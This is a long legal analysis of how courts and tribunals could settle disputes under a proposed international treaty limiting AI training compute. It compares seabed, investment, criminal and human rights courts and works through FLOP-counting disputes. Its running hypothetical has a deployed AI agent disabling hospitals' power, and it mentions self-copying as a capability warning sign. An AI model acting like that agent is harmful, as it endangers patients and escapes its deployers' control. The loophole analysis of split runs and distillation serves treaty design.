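| Dispute under Article 187 | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| One state against another over the seabed rules | State D alleges that State A let its developer train above the limit |
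| A state and the Authority, over a breach of the rules or a misuse of the Authority's powers | State B complains that inspectors searched a site outside their mandate, or the treaty agency sues State B for locking them out |
| The parties to a contract, over its terms or their conduct under it | A licensed developer and the treaty agency disagree about whether fine-tuning counts towards the licensed FLOP |
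| A would-be contractor against the Authority, over a refused contract or a legal issue in negotiating one | A developer challenges the refusal of a training licence |
| A state or a sponsored company against the Authority, over damage from its wrongful acts | A developer claims compensation after an inspector leaks its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Any other dispute that the convention assigns to the Chamber | A deployer challenges an order to switch off an agent, if the AI treaty provides for such cases |

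The leaked weights have a close parallel in the seabed rules, which make the Authority liable if its staff disclose a contractor's industrial secrets.

The list does not include victims. A fishing village that lost its catch to a mining company could not sue the company in the Chamber, because the village has no contract with it. For the same reason, the hospitals could not sue the developer, and State D could not sue it either. If drafters copied Article 187 word for word, AI companies could use the court to challenge their regulator, but people harmed by those companies could not use it to sue them.

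Some of the procedural rules are worth copying. When a sponsored company is a party, its sponsoring state must receive notice and may make its own statements. If the company sues another state, that state can ask the sponsor to appear on the company's behalf. A defendant in a company case has two months to answer, compared with up to six months for each pleading in a case between states. Either party to a contract can insist on commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer any question about the convention's seabed rules to the Chamber, which keeps the interpretation of the treaty with one body. The Chamber's decisions are enforceable in every member state as if that state's highest court had made them. No comparable rule makes ICJ judgments enforceable in national courts.

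Nobody brought the Chamber a contested case for three decades after the convention came into force in 1994. Then, in June 2026, two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, sued the Authority. One of them, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), is a Nauruan company that Nauru sponsors. Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that a sister company in the United States, which has never joined the convention, was applying for American licences to mine much of the same seabed. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that an American executive order of April 2025 had encouraged such applications.

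The International Seabed Authority asked NORI whether it was helping anyone to take seabed resources outside the treaty. NORI replied that it could not answer properly without knowing the procedure and the legal basis for the questions, and then sued. In its order of 18 July in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), ITLOS took three short paragraphs to accept that NORI could sue, since the company was sponsored by a member state and had a contract with the Authority. Nauru's vice-president also addressed the court for half an hour, although the Authority had asked the judges to withdraw the invitation.

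The judges let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stressed that the orders did not prejudge jurisdiction or the merits. That is correct, since the judges had found only that they appeared to have jurisdiction. Even so, a private company had sued an international regulator and obtained a binding order in about six weeks.

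The dispute also exposes a weakness in admitting companies one at a time. NORI and its American sister company are separate legal persons, so NORI can say that it has done nothing outside the treaty. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote that the merits phase may have to decide whether this is "a misuse of the doctrine of separate legal personality", as Antsygina reports. An AI developer could easily do the same by holding a licence through a subsidiary in State A while a sister company trained a forbidden model in a country outside the treaty. To prevent this, the treaty could define a developer as the group of companies under common control and make the group's compliance a condition of every licence. The court could then hold the licensed subsidiary responsible for its sister's conduct, even without jurisdiction over the sister.

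States might not need a new court for such cases. According to ITLOS's *Jurisdiction*, the tribunal is open to non-state parties if another agreement gives it jurisdiction and everyone in the case has accepted that agreement. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea refers to agreements related to its own purposes. An AI treaty would be far from those purposes and from most of the judges' experience, which is with ships, fish and sea boundaries.

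### The treaty agency

International organisations can hold legal claims of their own. After extremists assassinated the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, the ICJ advised that the UN could claim compensation from the government responsible, although the UN could not be a party to a case before the ICJ. An AI treaty could give its agency the right to bring claims and a court to hear them. The European Commission, for example, regularly sues EU members in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to carry out EU law. An agency that can sue is useful when no government wants to offend an important neighbour by suing it.

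If an agency can sue, others should be able to sue it too, because it will normally be immune in national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, an American appeals court held in 2016 that the UN was immune, and they had no international court to turn to. If inspectors accidentally shut down a hospital's computers while disabling a forbidden model, the hospital would face the same obstacle unless the treaty named a court that could hear its claim. A provision like Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would not be enough, since it lets only states, state enterprises and sponsored companies bring claims against the International Seabed Authority.

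### Investors against states

Foreign investors can already sue governments. Under some 2,000 investment treaties, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to pay them if it takes their property. Most of these treaties let an investor bring a claim before arbitrators without its home government's help. The investor is nearly always the claimant and the state the defendant.

Suppose a company from State A owns a data centre in State B, and State B closes it to comply with a new ban on large training runs. The company expected the site to earn $500 million a year for eight more years, which is worth about $2.67 billion today at a discount rate of 10% a year. If the company can reopen the site for ordinary cloud computing and earn $200 million a year, it keeps about $1.07 billion of that value and loses $1.6 billion, or 60%.

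The company would first need an investment treaty between States A and B. The United States and China have no such treaty. A company without one might transfer the data centre to a subsidiary in a country with better treaty protection, but arbitrators rejected this tactic in 2015 in a case brought by Philip Morris, which had restructured its Australian business before challenging Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes.

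The company would then argue that closing the site amounted to taking its property. Arbitrators usually accept this only if the investment has lost nearly all its value, so a 60% loss would probably fall short. State B could also cite *Methanex v. United States* (2005), which concerned California's ban on a petrol additive. The arbitrators held that a non-discriminatory regulation, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not normally a taking. They made an exception where the government had given the investor specific commitments. A signed promise from State B that the company could train models there for ten years might therefore decide the case.

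Other bans have cost governments a lot of money. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay the Swedish utility Vattenfall about €1.4 billion to end its claims over the early closure of nuclear power stations. In 2022, arbitrators ordered Italy to pay the oil company Rockhopper about €190 million after a ban on drilling near the coast, although a committee annulled the award in 2025. Even if State B had a good defence, the prospect of several such claims could make it slow to close anything.

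Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle could help. It allows states to act against serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain. They point to a trade dispute over asbestos, in which the WTO's appeal judges allowed governments to rely in good faith on respected minority scientific opinion. State B could use the same reasoning if experts disagreed about the danger of a model. But Druzin and colleagues accept that precaution does not cancel a state's investment obligations, so it would strengthen State B's defence but not guarantee its success.

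An express exclusion of investor claims against measures that carry out the ban would be safer. The trans-Pacific trade pact in force since 2018 lets governments block such claims against tobacco controls, and an AI treaty could include a similar provision. The exclusion would work only between members of the AI treaty. If State A stayed outside it, State A's investment treaty with State B would continue to apply, and State B could owe compensation to State A's developers for enforcing the ban against them.

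The UN's draft plans for a standing investment court now include a separate appeals tribunal. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that delegates at the March session broadly supported jurisdiction over claims under investment treaties. Some also wanted to include claims under contracts and national laws. That would help a data centre owner whose best claim was under a power supply contract with State B's government.

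Delegates widely felt that a state's consent to exclusive jurisdiction should be express. In the simplest case, both states would list the same investment treaty. If only State B had listed its treaty with State A, it would have to seek State A's consent, either for all disputes under the treaty or for each case. Foreign courts would enforce only orders to pay money, so an order to reopen a data centre would bind State B, but the data centre's owner could not enforce it abroad.

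The most useful open question for an AI treaty is whether states could bring counterclaims. Suppose the same company owned the data centre and deployed the agent, and its weak security had let the agent damage State B's own power grid. If the company sued State B over the closure, State B could ask the tribunal to deduct the damage from any compensation. Delegates had not settled how to bring such claims within the tribunal's jurisdiction. A counterclaim would also depend on the investor suing first, and the hospitals in State D would gain nothing from it.

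### Criminal courts

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only human beings. France proposed adding companies at the 1998 Rome conference that adopted the court's statute, but delegates could not agree, partly because many countries did not recognise corporate crime. The court could therefore in principle try the developer's chief executive, but not the developer itself. Even then, none of the court's four crimes fits the incident well. Attacking a hospital can be a war crime, but only in an armed conflict. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so it would not cover an accident.

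Oscar Pearce of the Australian National University thinks an AI treaty should borrow from the ICC. Pearce argued on Opinio Juris in 2025 that inspectorates such as the IAEA deal mainly with governments, whereas the likely offenders against an AI moratorium are private companies and researchers. Pearce also worries that a company could carry out forbidden development in one country and profit from it in another, where the authorities have no practical way to check what it did abroad.

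Pearce would start with complementarity, the rule that the ICC acts only where national authorities are unwilling or unable to act. In 2013 the ICC's judges left Libya's former intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, to the Libyan courts, which were already pursuing the case. They refused to do the same for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of Libya's former ruler, partly because a militia held him and the government could not bring him to court. Under a similar rule, State A would have the first chance to prosecute the developer's managers. The AI court could step in if State A did nothing or staged an investigation to protect them.

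The ICC's test of inability would need rewriting, because it requires a national justice system to have collapsed or become unavailable. State A's courts might work well and still have nobody who can tell how much computing a training run used. Unwillingness would be more common than inability, because State A could gain a great deal from a developer that broke the limit and went unpunished, whereas few governments gain from their citizens' war crimes.

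Pearce also recommends studying the ICC's cooperation rules, since the data centre, the developers and the company may all be in different countries. ICC members must arrest suspects, hand over records and freeze assets on request, and an AI court would need similar help to obtain State B's server logs. But the ICC relies on its members to carry out these duties. Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 without arresting him, despite the court's warrant.

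Pearce concedes that the ICC tries people, whereas AI rules would mostly target companies, and that exceeding a limit on training may seem far less heinous than genocide. Pearce also thinks it unlikely that states would bring dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and suggests penalties such as the fines in the EU's AI Act. Complementarity would also be useful for fines, and governments would probably accept it more readily there than in trials that could end in prison.

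An international court has tried companies only once, for the narrow offence of contempt of court. In 2014, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court near The Hague, charged two Lebanese media companies with publishing information about alleged confidential witnesses. The first judge held that the court could try only human beings. The appeal judges disagreed, reasoning that "person" in the contempt rule could include a company and that the court needed the power to protect its own proceedings. The court convicted one of the companies, Akhbar Beirut, in 2016 and fined it €6,000.

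That ruling applied only to contempt of court, not to the bombings and killings that the tribunal was set up to try. It would support fining a developer that deleted its training logs after the AI court had asked for them, but convicting the developer for the training itself would require clear wording in the treaty. The African Union adopted such wording in 2014 for a planned criminal chamber of its own court, but that agreement is not yet in force.

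MIRI's draft leaves punishment mostly to national authorities. *Article IX* requires each party to set up or empower an agency that penalises restricted research in proportion to the violation. The crime against humanity suggested in its footnote would cover researchers who deliberately pursue ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". That wording would be hard to apply, because prosecutors would have to prove a state of mind that few researchers would admit to. A researcher who sincerely believed that superintelligence would cure cancer, for example, would be pursuing it deliberately, but not knowingly at everyone's expense.

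If ICC members added an AI crime to the court's statute, the court still could not prosecute that crime when it was committed by a national, or on the territory, of a member state that had not accepted the amendment. The United States and China are not members. A separate AI treaty that required every party to prosecute or extradite offenders, as the UN Convention against Torture does for torturers, would probably reach more researchers than a new ICC crime.

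### Complaints to human rights courts

Individuals can already sue states in regional human rights courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa, though in the Americas and Africa they mostly have to go through a commission. Druzin and colleagues see this as the most practical way to test whether governments must regulate dangerous AI. They argue that the right to life obliges a state to act against a possible threat of extinction even though nobody can say how likely it is. They note that other areas of international law may recognise precaution, but it can be hard to find a court with jurisdiction, whereas human rights courts already hear complaints. They take climate litigation as their model.

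The climate cases suggest that some of these complaints would succeed. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court let the association sue but rejected the complaints of four individual members, because they had not shown that climate change affected them seriously enough. A person who merely feared superintelligence would probably fail for the same reason, but a patient who nearly died when the power went out would have a much better claim.

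Once the patient had tried the national courts, a complaint against State D for leaving its hospitals unprotected would be straightforward. A complaint against State A would be harder. On the same day as the Swiss ruling, the European court rejected a case by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the effects of the other countries' emissions on people in Portugal were not enough to give those countries jurisdiction over the applicants. In a 2017 advisory opinion on environmental damage, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the broader view that a state can owe duties to people abroad if it controls the activity that harms them. State A's power to license its developer might meet that test.

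Human rights courts do not hear complaints against companies, and they have no jurisdiction over the two leading AI powers. China belongs to none of the regional systems, and the United States has never accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. Companies can, however, bring claims in the European court. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The owner of a closed data centre in a European state could therefore complain that the ban had violated its right to property.

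### AI systems

No international court would accept an AI system as a party today. A party needs legal personality, which is the ability to hold rights and duties, and no country has given it to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI system could not be named as an inventor on a patent.

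Legal personality does not have to depend on consciousness. Companies have it, and in 2017 New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River, with human guardians to speak for it. But an AI agent owns nothing, so if it were the defendant, State D would win a judgment that the agent could not pay. The developer and deployer could also argue that State D's claim was against the agent and not them. A treaty could require the agent to hold insurance, but it could just as easily require the deployer to hold it.

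In many countries, maritime law lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship itself, and a court can hold the ship in port until its owner appears and provides security. If nobody knew who had deployed a harmful AI agent, an AI court could similarly freeze the computers running it. This would work less well than holding a ship, because the agent's owner could run another copy of it elsewhere.

Whether an AI system should ever be a claimant depends on whether it has interests that the law ought to protect. Bajgar and Horenovsky note in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that their proposed system could one day cover the rights of "digital minds", but that no global consensus currently supports this. A court could not settle whether an AI system has such interests by admitting it as a party. Someone would still have to decide who instructed its lawyers,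 and the developer would have a conflict of interest.

### Direct claims against companies or national courts

Bajgar and Horenovsky think that holding AI developers and operators to account "almost inevitably needs to be done through national legal systems", because enforcement happens there. They are right about enforcement. National courts can seize bank accounts, order companies to disclose documents and hear thousands of claimants, whereas an international court with fifteen judges could not hear every hospital and household in State D. National courts also already have power over companies without a new treaty.

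But victims of foreign companies have often struggled to find a national court that will hear them. After a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The judge sent the case to India in 1986, and three years later the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million, which many survivors considered far too little. Some courts have since become more open to such cases. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The hospitals' chances would therefore depend heavily on which country State A was.

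Direct claims in the AI court would remove that element of luck. One court could examine the developer in State A, the data centre in State B and the deployer in State C, instead of three national courts each blaming a company in another country. The Seabed Chamber's decisions are enforceable like those of a country's highest court, and adopting the same rule would meet part of the objection about enforcement. But the treaty would have to impose duties on companies directly, which few treaties do. Governments that hesitate to accept a court for themselves may also be even less willing to expose their most valuable companies to it.

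The treaty should probably treat the two kinds of company case differently. Developers need direct access to the AI court when they challenge the treaty agency, because the agency would be immune in national courts and State A might not want to argue its developer's case. Victims should normally start in national courts, and the treaty should require State A to keep its courts open to them. If those courts refused to hear the hospitals, or delayed for years, the hospitals could sue the developer in the AI court. This would apply Pearce's idea of complementarity to compensation as well as punishment. State A would have to let foreign judges decide whether its courts had done their job, which the ICC's members have already accepted for much more serious matters.

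## Claims that a state has allowed forbidden AI development

Suppose the training run in State B broke a limit in the treaty, but the model is still on the developer's servers and has not yet disabled anything or harmed anyone. State D learns of the run and wants to sue State A for allowing it.

State D would have to identify a rule that bound State A on the date of the run and show that the run broke it. It would also have to show that State A carried out the run itself or failed in its duty to stop the developer. It would have to prove damage only if the rule made damage part of the breach. In 2001, the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, left damage out of its general definition of a state's wrongful act because a state can break many rules without hurting anyone.

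### What the drafts forbid

Drafters can forbid a quantity of training, a level of capability, or work that leads towards that level. The MIRI draft forbids all three. The compute-cap draft has no separate ban on work that leads towards superintelligence.

| Kind of rule | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and no post-training run above 10²³; runs above 10²² need approval | No development, deployment, transfer, possession or use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation of systems above 10²¹ |
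| Capability | No AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | No AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and none that exceeds humans "in most or all domains" |
| Steps towards it | No "activities that materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement" | No separate rule |

With expert help, judges can establish how many operations a training run took and whether the total exceeds a numerical limit such as 10²⁴, regardless of what anyone thinks of the model. Scher and colleagues make the same point, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But states can still dispute the measurement, as they did under that treaty. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviets of exceeding the cap, and seismologists disagreed about how to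 convert tremors into kilotons.

Units cause a similar problem. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A literal reading of the definition would leave most of that work uncounted. If judges counted two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, a run of 1.04 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations would count as 0.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be lawful. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by using the higher of two counts.

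Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can also change the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Suppose the limit drops to 5 × 10²³ operations while an approved run is already at 6 × 10²³. A state is normally responsible only for breaking rules that bound it at the time, so the operations done before the change were lawful. But Article IV requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, so the developer could finish the run only with the technical body's approval.

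Capability is much harder to prove. No safe experiment could show that a system would succeed in destroying humanity, and State A could always argue that the attempt would have failed. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* objects that a ban defined by outcome cannot apply until too late, since "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". MIRI's definition avoids the literal form of this objection because it depends on what a system could do rather than what it has done, but the difficulty of proving capability is nearly as serious a problem.

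Scher and colleagues partly solve this problem with a presumption. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, Article II requires everyone to assume that it was aiming at superintelligence. State D could then win on the main ban as well by proving that the training exceeded a numerical limit. But the draft leaves open whether State A may rebut the assumption, for example by showing that the model only predicts the weather. The presumption also does not cover a dangerous model that stays below the limits.

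Miotti's definition of AGI would probably produce more litigation. Judges would have to decide whether "human-level" means an average adult or a specialist, and how many tasks count as a wide variety. Researchers disagree about whether today's models qualify as AGI, so a strict court could find the home state of every large developer in breach on the day the treaty took effect. Article II of Miotti's draft also bans "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", and the only test for danger in Article I's definitions is "severe global or national security risks".

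Vagueness may matter less than it seems. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) suggests that a ban might work even though AGI is hard to define, and national courts often apply vague terms. The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not a ban that companies mostly avoid, as multinationals avoid most of their tax. This seems only half right, because a precise limit is the easiest kind to stay just under. If the limit is 10²⁴, a developer can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²³. A vague standard at least leaves the developer unsure how close it can safely go. A numerical limit for ordinary cases, backed by a broader rule against obvious evasion, would probably work better than either alone.

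The lawyer would instead ban specific warning signs, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, and compares them with nuclear thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The comparison is loose, because the IAEA uses the 8-kilogram figure to plan inspections and a state may lawfully hold far more. Still, a court could apply a capability threshold if the treaty specified the test, who runs it and the pass mark. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A capability test could therefore govern the release of a finished model, but State A could not use it to decide which training runs to stop.

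The ban on activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence is narrower than it sounds, because the words "as described in this Agreement" refer to activities listed elsewhere in the text. A judge would probably want to find the activity on that list. Article VIII, on research, lists training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. It is unclear whether a method that cut the computing needed by 30% would count. Ten such methods combined would cut it by 97%, though each might not look dramatic on its own.

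The draft's research division would help here because it classifies restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. If the division had published a category before the work began, the court could decide whether the work fell within that category, leaving aside the exemption for applied research. State A would have a good defence if the division had published nothing by then.

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* says that unsettled technical wording is "not actually an obstacle" to negotiating a treaty. That is fair for negotiators, who can leave numbers to annexes and committees, but judges have to apply whatever wording the negotiators leave them.

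### Counting the training compute

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a rule of thumb that OpenAI researchers set out in 2020:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

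Suppose the developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A developer trains a model with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 16% below a limit of 10²⁴. The developer then uses another 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train the model to be a better agent, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁴, 4% over the limit.

Article IV of the MIRI draft, however, limits each training run rather than the total, and sets a lower cap, 10²³, for post-training. Article II defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". The later run is twice the cap, so State A would be in breach even if the first run had been tiny.

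State A would cite the drafters' commentary, where Scher and colleagues say the post-training cap "is meant to apply" to models created before the agreement. On that view, the later run is an ordinary run of 2 × 10²³, far below 10²⁴, and both runs were lawful. State D could reply that the two runs were a single process of 1.04 × 10²⁴, but it would need evidence that the developer planned them together.

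State D has the better argument on the cap itself. Under the Vienna Convention, judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They use drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or to resolve real doubt. Article II covers all training after pre-training and then, "in addition", any training of older models. The second part would be pointless if only older models counted. If the drafters want the narrower rule, they should rewrite the definition.

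Miotti sets the limit for a system, measured by "the compute required to develop" it. Later training is part of development, so it counts toward the total, and the model is over the limit if the judges count 16-bit operations in full. State A might still argue that "required" differs from "used", because a more efficient developer could have built the same model with 0.95 × 10²⁴ operations.

A margin of 4% is also smaller than the error in the rule of thumb. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. This can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The original run then takes 8 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which alone is over the limit, although the model is the same. MIRI's definition refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which favours counting the repeated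 work. State A would call it absurd that a memory-saving technique could make a lawful model forbidden. An official counting formula in an annex would prevent this argument and take the negotiators little effort.

### Copies, distillation and divided runs

Copying a model involves no training, so making a thousand copies of a lawful model breaks neither draft's numerical limit. If the model already exceeds Miotti's limit, though, possessing each copy is another violation.

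A developer could also use copies to get around MIRI's post-training cap. It could train two copies in different skills, using 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP on each, and then average their parameters, which takes very little computation. Neither run would exceed the cap of 10²³ FLOP, but the merged model would benefit from 1.8 × 10²³. Or the developer could train one model ten times in a row, using 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP each time, which would raise its total from 8.4 × 10²³ to 1.74 × 10²⁴. A court might treat the ten runs as one if internal documents showed a single plan. The draft partly supports this, because its definition of a training run includes large-scale searches in which a developer trains many trial versions to find the best settings.

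Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher's computation counts, the total is 1.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the student is illegal. Under the MIRI draft it probably does not count, because generating text does not adjust the teacher's parameters.

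The gap is wider when the teacher predates the treaty, because further training of the teacher is capped at 10²³, while the student counts as a new model and is allowed ten times as much. MIRI's protection here is to limit runs above 10²² to a list of approved techniques, and the technical body could leave distillation off that list. Under Miotti's draft, judges would have to decide whether the computing "required" for the student includes what the teacher used to generate the training text, and perhaps the teacher's own training.

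Splitting a run between countries works less well. Suppose a developer does half of a 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in State B and half in State C. If the two data centres exchange updates during training, they are adjusting one set of parameters in one process. If State B's data centre finishes its half first and sends the half-trained model to State C, State C might call its half a separate run. But a separate run after pre-training is post-training, and 6 × 10²³ FLOP is six times the post-training cap. If State C replied that pre-training had not finished, the whole 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as one run.

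It is less clear which state would be in breach. Under Article IV, each party must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit, but the article does not settle whether a state that hosts half of a training run has permitted all of it. Scher and colleagues address this problem for research in Article VIII, which forbids states to fund, host or otherwise assist prohibited work. Each state is therefore responsible for its own part when, for example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Article IV needs a similar paragraph. It should also count toward the limit all the training that contributed to a model's final parameters, wherever it took place, including the training of any earlier model from which the new one was derived.

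### A state's own project or a company's

If State A's army had trained the model, State D's case would be fairly simple. Under Article IV, a party agrees "to not conduct" such training runs, and an army's conduct counts as the state's own. State A could not defend itself by showing that it had tried hard to comply.

If a company carried out the run, whether State A breached the treaty depends on what it promised. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which a state breaches if the outcome does not come about, from an obligation of conduct, which it breaches only if it does not make a proper effort. The verbs in the drafts suggest different obligations. Under MIRI's Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, which sounds like an obligation of result. Under Article IV, it agrees not to "permit" forbidden runs, and a government whose developer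 had deceived it would argue that it could not permit a run it did not know about. In Miotti's draft, each state undertakes "to prohibit" forbidden systems, which State A might claim to have done by passing a law.

In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide is a duty of conduct. It required Serbia to use the means it had, whether or not they would succeed, and the court found that Serbia had failed to do so over the Srebrenica massacre. The court added that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. Judges would probably read a duty to prevent forbidden AI training similarly, because governments rarely guarantee the behaviour of every company on their territory. State A could then be lax for years without breaching the duty to prevent, until a developer carried out a forbidden run. Separate duties to report and license would make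 it possible to hold State A responsible earlier. How much effort State A owes is a question of due diligence.

If states want a guarantee, the treaty should make each party responsible for any run above the limit on its territory, whatever precautions that party took. The treaty should also use "shall". In the MIRI draft, each party promises that it "does not" develop superintelligence, whereas the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "shall not". State A might argue that the present tense describes a policy and not a duty. Using "shall" would avoid that argument, though State A would probably lose it anyway because the ICJ looks at substance. In 1994 the court held that signed minutes of a meeting bound Qatar and Bahrain, even though Bahrain's foreign minister denied having meant to conclude a treaty.

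### When a dispute exists

The ICJ can decide only a dispute that already exists when a case begins. In April 2014, the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued the United Kingdom for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations. In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom*, the ICJ (2016) dismissed the case solely on the ground that the two states had no dispute when it began. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

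According to the ICJ's press release, a dispute exists when the evidence shows that the defendant "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the claimant positively opposed its views. In principle, the judges decide whether a dispute existed on the date the claimant filed its case. In its case against the United Kingdom, the Marshall Islands relied on statements it had made at international meetings. The most pointed statement, made at a conference in Mexico two months before it sued, accused all nuclear-armed states of failing to meet their legal obligations. The United Kingdom had not attended the conference, and the statement gave no details of British conduct.

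Judge James Crawford protested in his dissent that the ICJ had never before rejected a case outright on this ground and that the awareness requirement was new. He preferred the older, more flexible approach, under which judges could also consider what the parties said after filing. That seems the more sensible rule, since the two governments plainly disagreed by the time they were arguing in The Hague. The dismissal was also harder to remedy than most. A claimant can usually fix a defect of notice by writing a letter and suing again, but in 2017 the United Kingdom changed its general declaration to exclude nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent.

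If the AI court adopted the same test, State D should write to State A, name the developer and the data centre, give the dates and estimated FLOP, cite the articles and ask State A to stop the run. A speech at the UN about reckless AI companies would not be enough to establish a dispute. MIRI's complaints procedure would almost guarantee a dispute, because it starts with a notice to the accused government, and a denial would show that the two sides disagreed.

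A state's silence can also show that it rejects a claim. In the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), Myanmar had left a Gambian diplomatic note about genocide unanswered for a month. The judges inferred that Myanmar rejected the accusation, given how serious it was and how much Myanmar already knew about it. With MIRI's five-day deadline for a reply, a shorter silence might be enough to support the same inference.

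The letter should list every rule that State D may want to rely on. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the ICJ refused to hear part of Belgium's case because Belgium's diplomatic notes had raised only the UN Convention against Torture, not customary law. If State D complained only about the limit of 10²⁴, it might be unable to add a claim later about prohibited research. But a detailed letter warns State A and the developer, which may then destroy evidence. A treaty could avoid this by treating the filing of a case as sufficient notice.

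### States that have suffered no injury

Until the agent attacks its hospitals, State D is no worse off than any other party. That might have ended its case in 1966, when the ICJ dismissed claims by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia. The court held, again on the president's casting vote, that neither country had a legal right or interest of its own at stake.

The court has since taken a different approach to some treaties. *Belgium v. Senegal* concerned Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, who had lived in Senegal since 1990. Under the torture convention, Senegal had to prosecute Habré or extradite him. The judges held that all parties to the convention have a shared interest in seeing these duties carried out, so Belgium could sue without showing special injury. They ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without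 further delay, and a special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar, a country thousands of miles away, over the persecution of the Rohingya, with the backing of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Myanmar argued that the state specially affected was neighbouring Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees. In 2022 the ICJ held, by 15 votes to 1, that The Gambia's common interest in the Genocide Convention was enough for it to sue. Bangladesh had made a reservation to the convention's clause on the court's jurisdiction, but the judges held that this did not stop The Gambia from suing.

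The Gambia's case against Myanmar shows that a state can obtain much more than a declaration even if it was not itself injured. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (EJIL: Talk!, *Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026). It had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Becker and Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026). Myanmar must investigate suspects, guarantee that it will not repeat the crimes, let displaced Rohingya return safely and compensate the victims, in an amount to be settled later, according to a summary by the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM, *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*).

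A ban on superintelligence fits this reasoning well. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, the parties recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them. The International Law Commission's 2001 rules may provide an even stronger basis for a claim. In a disarmament treaty, each party's restraint depends on everybody else's, so a breach can radically change the position of all the others, and each may then claim as an injured state. State D could make such a claim if State A's developer came close to superintelligence while the others held back.

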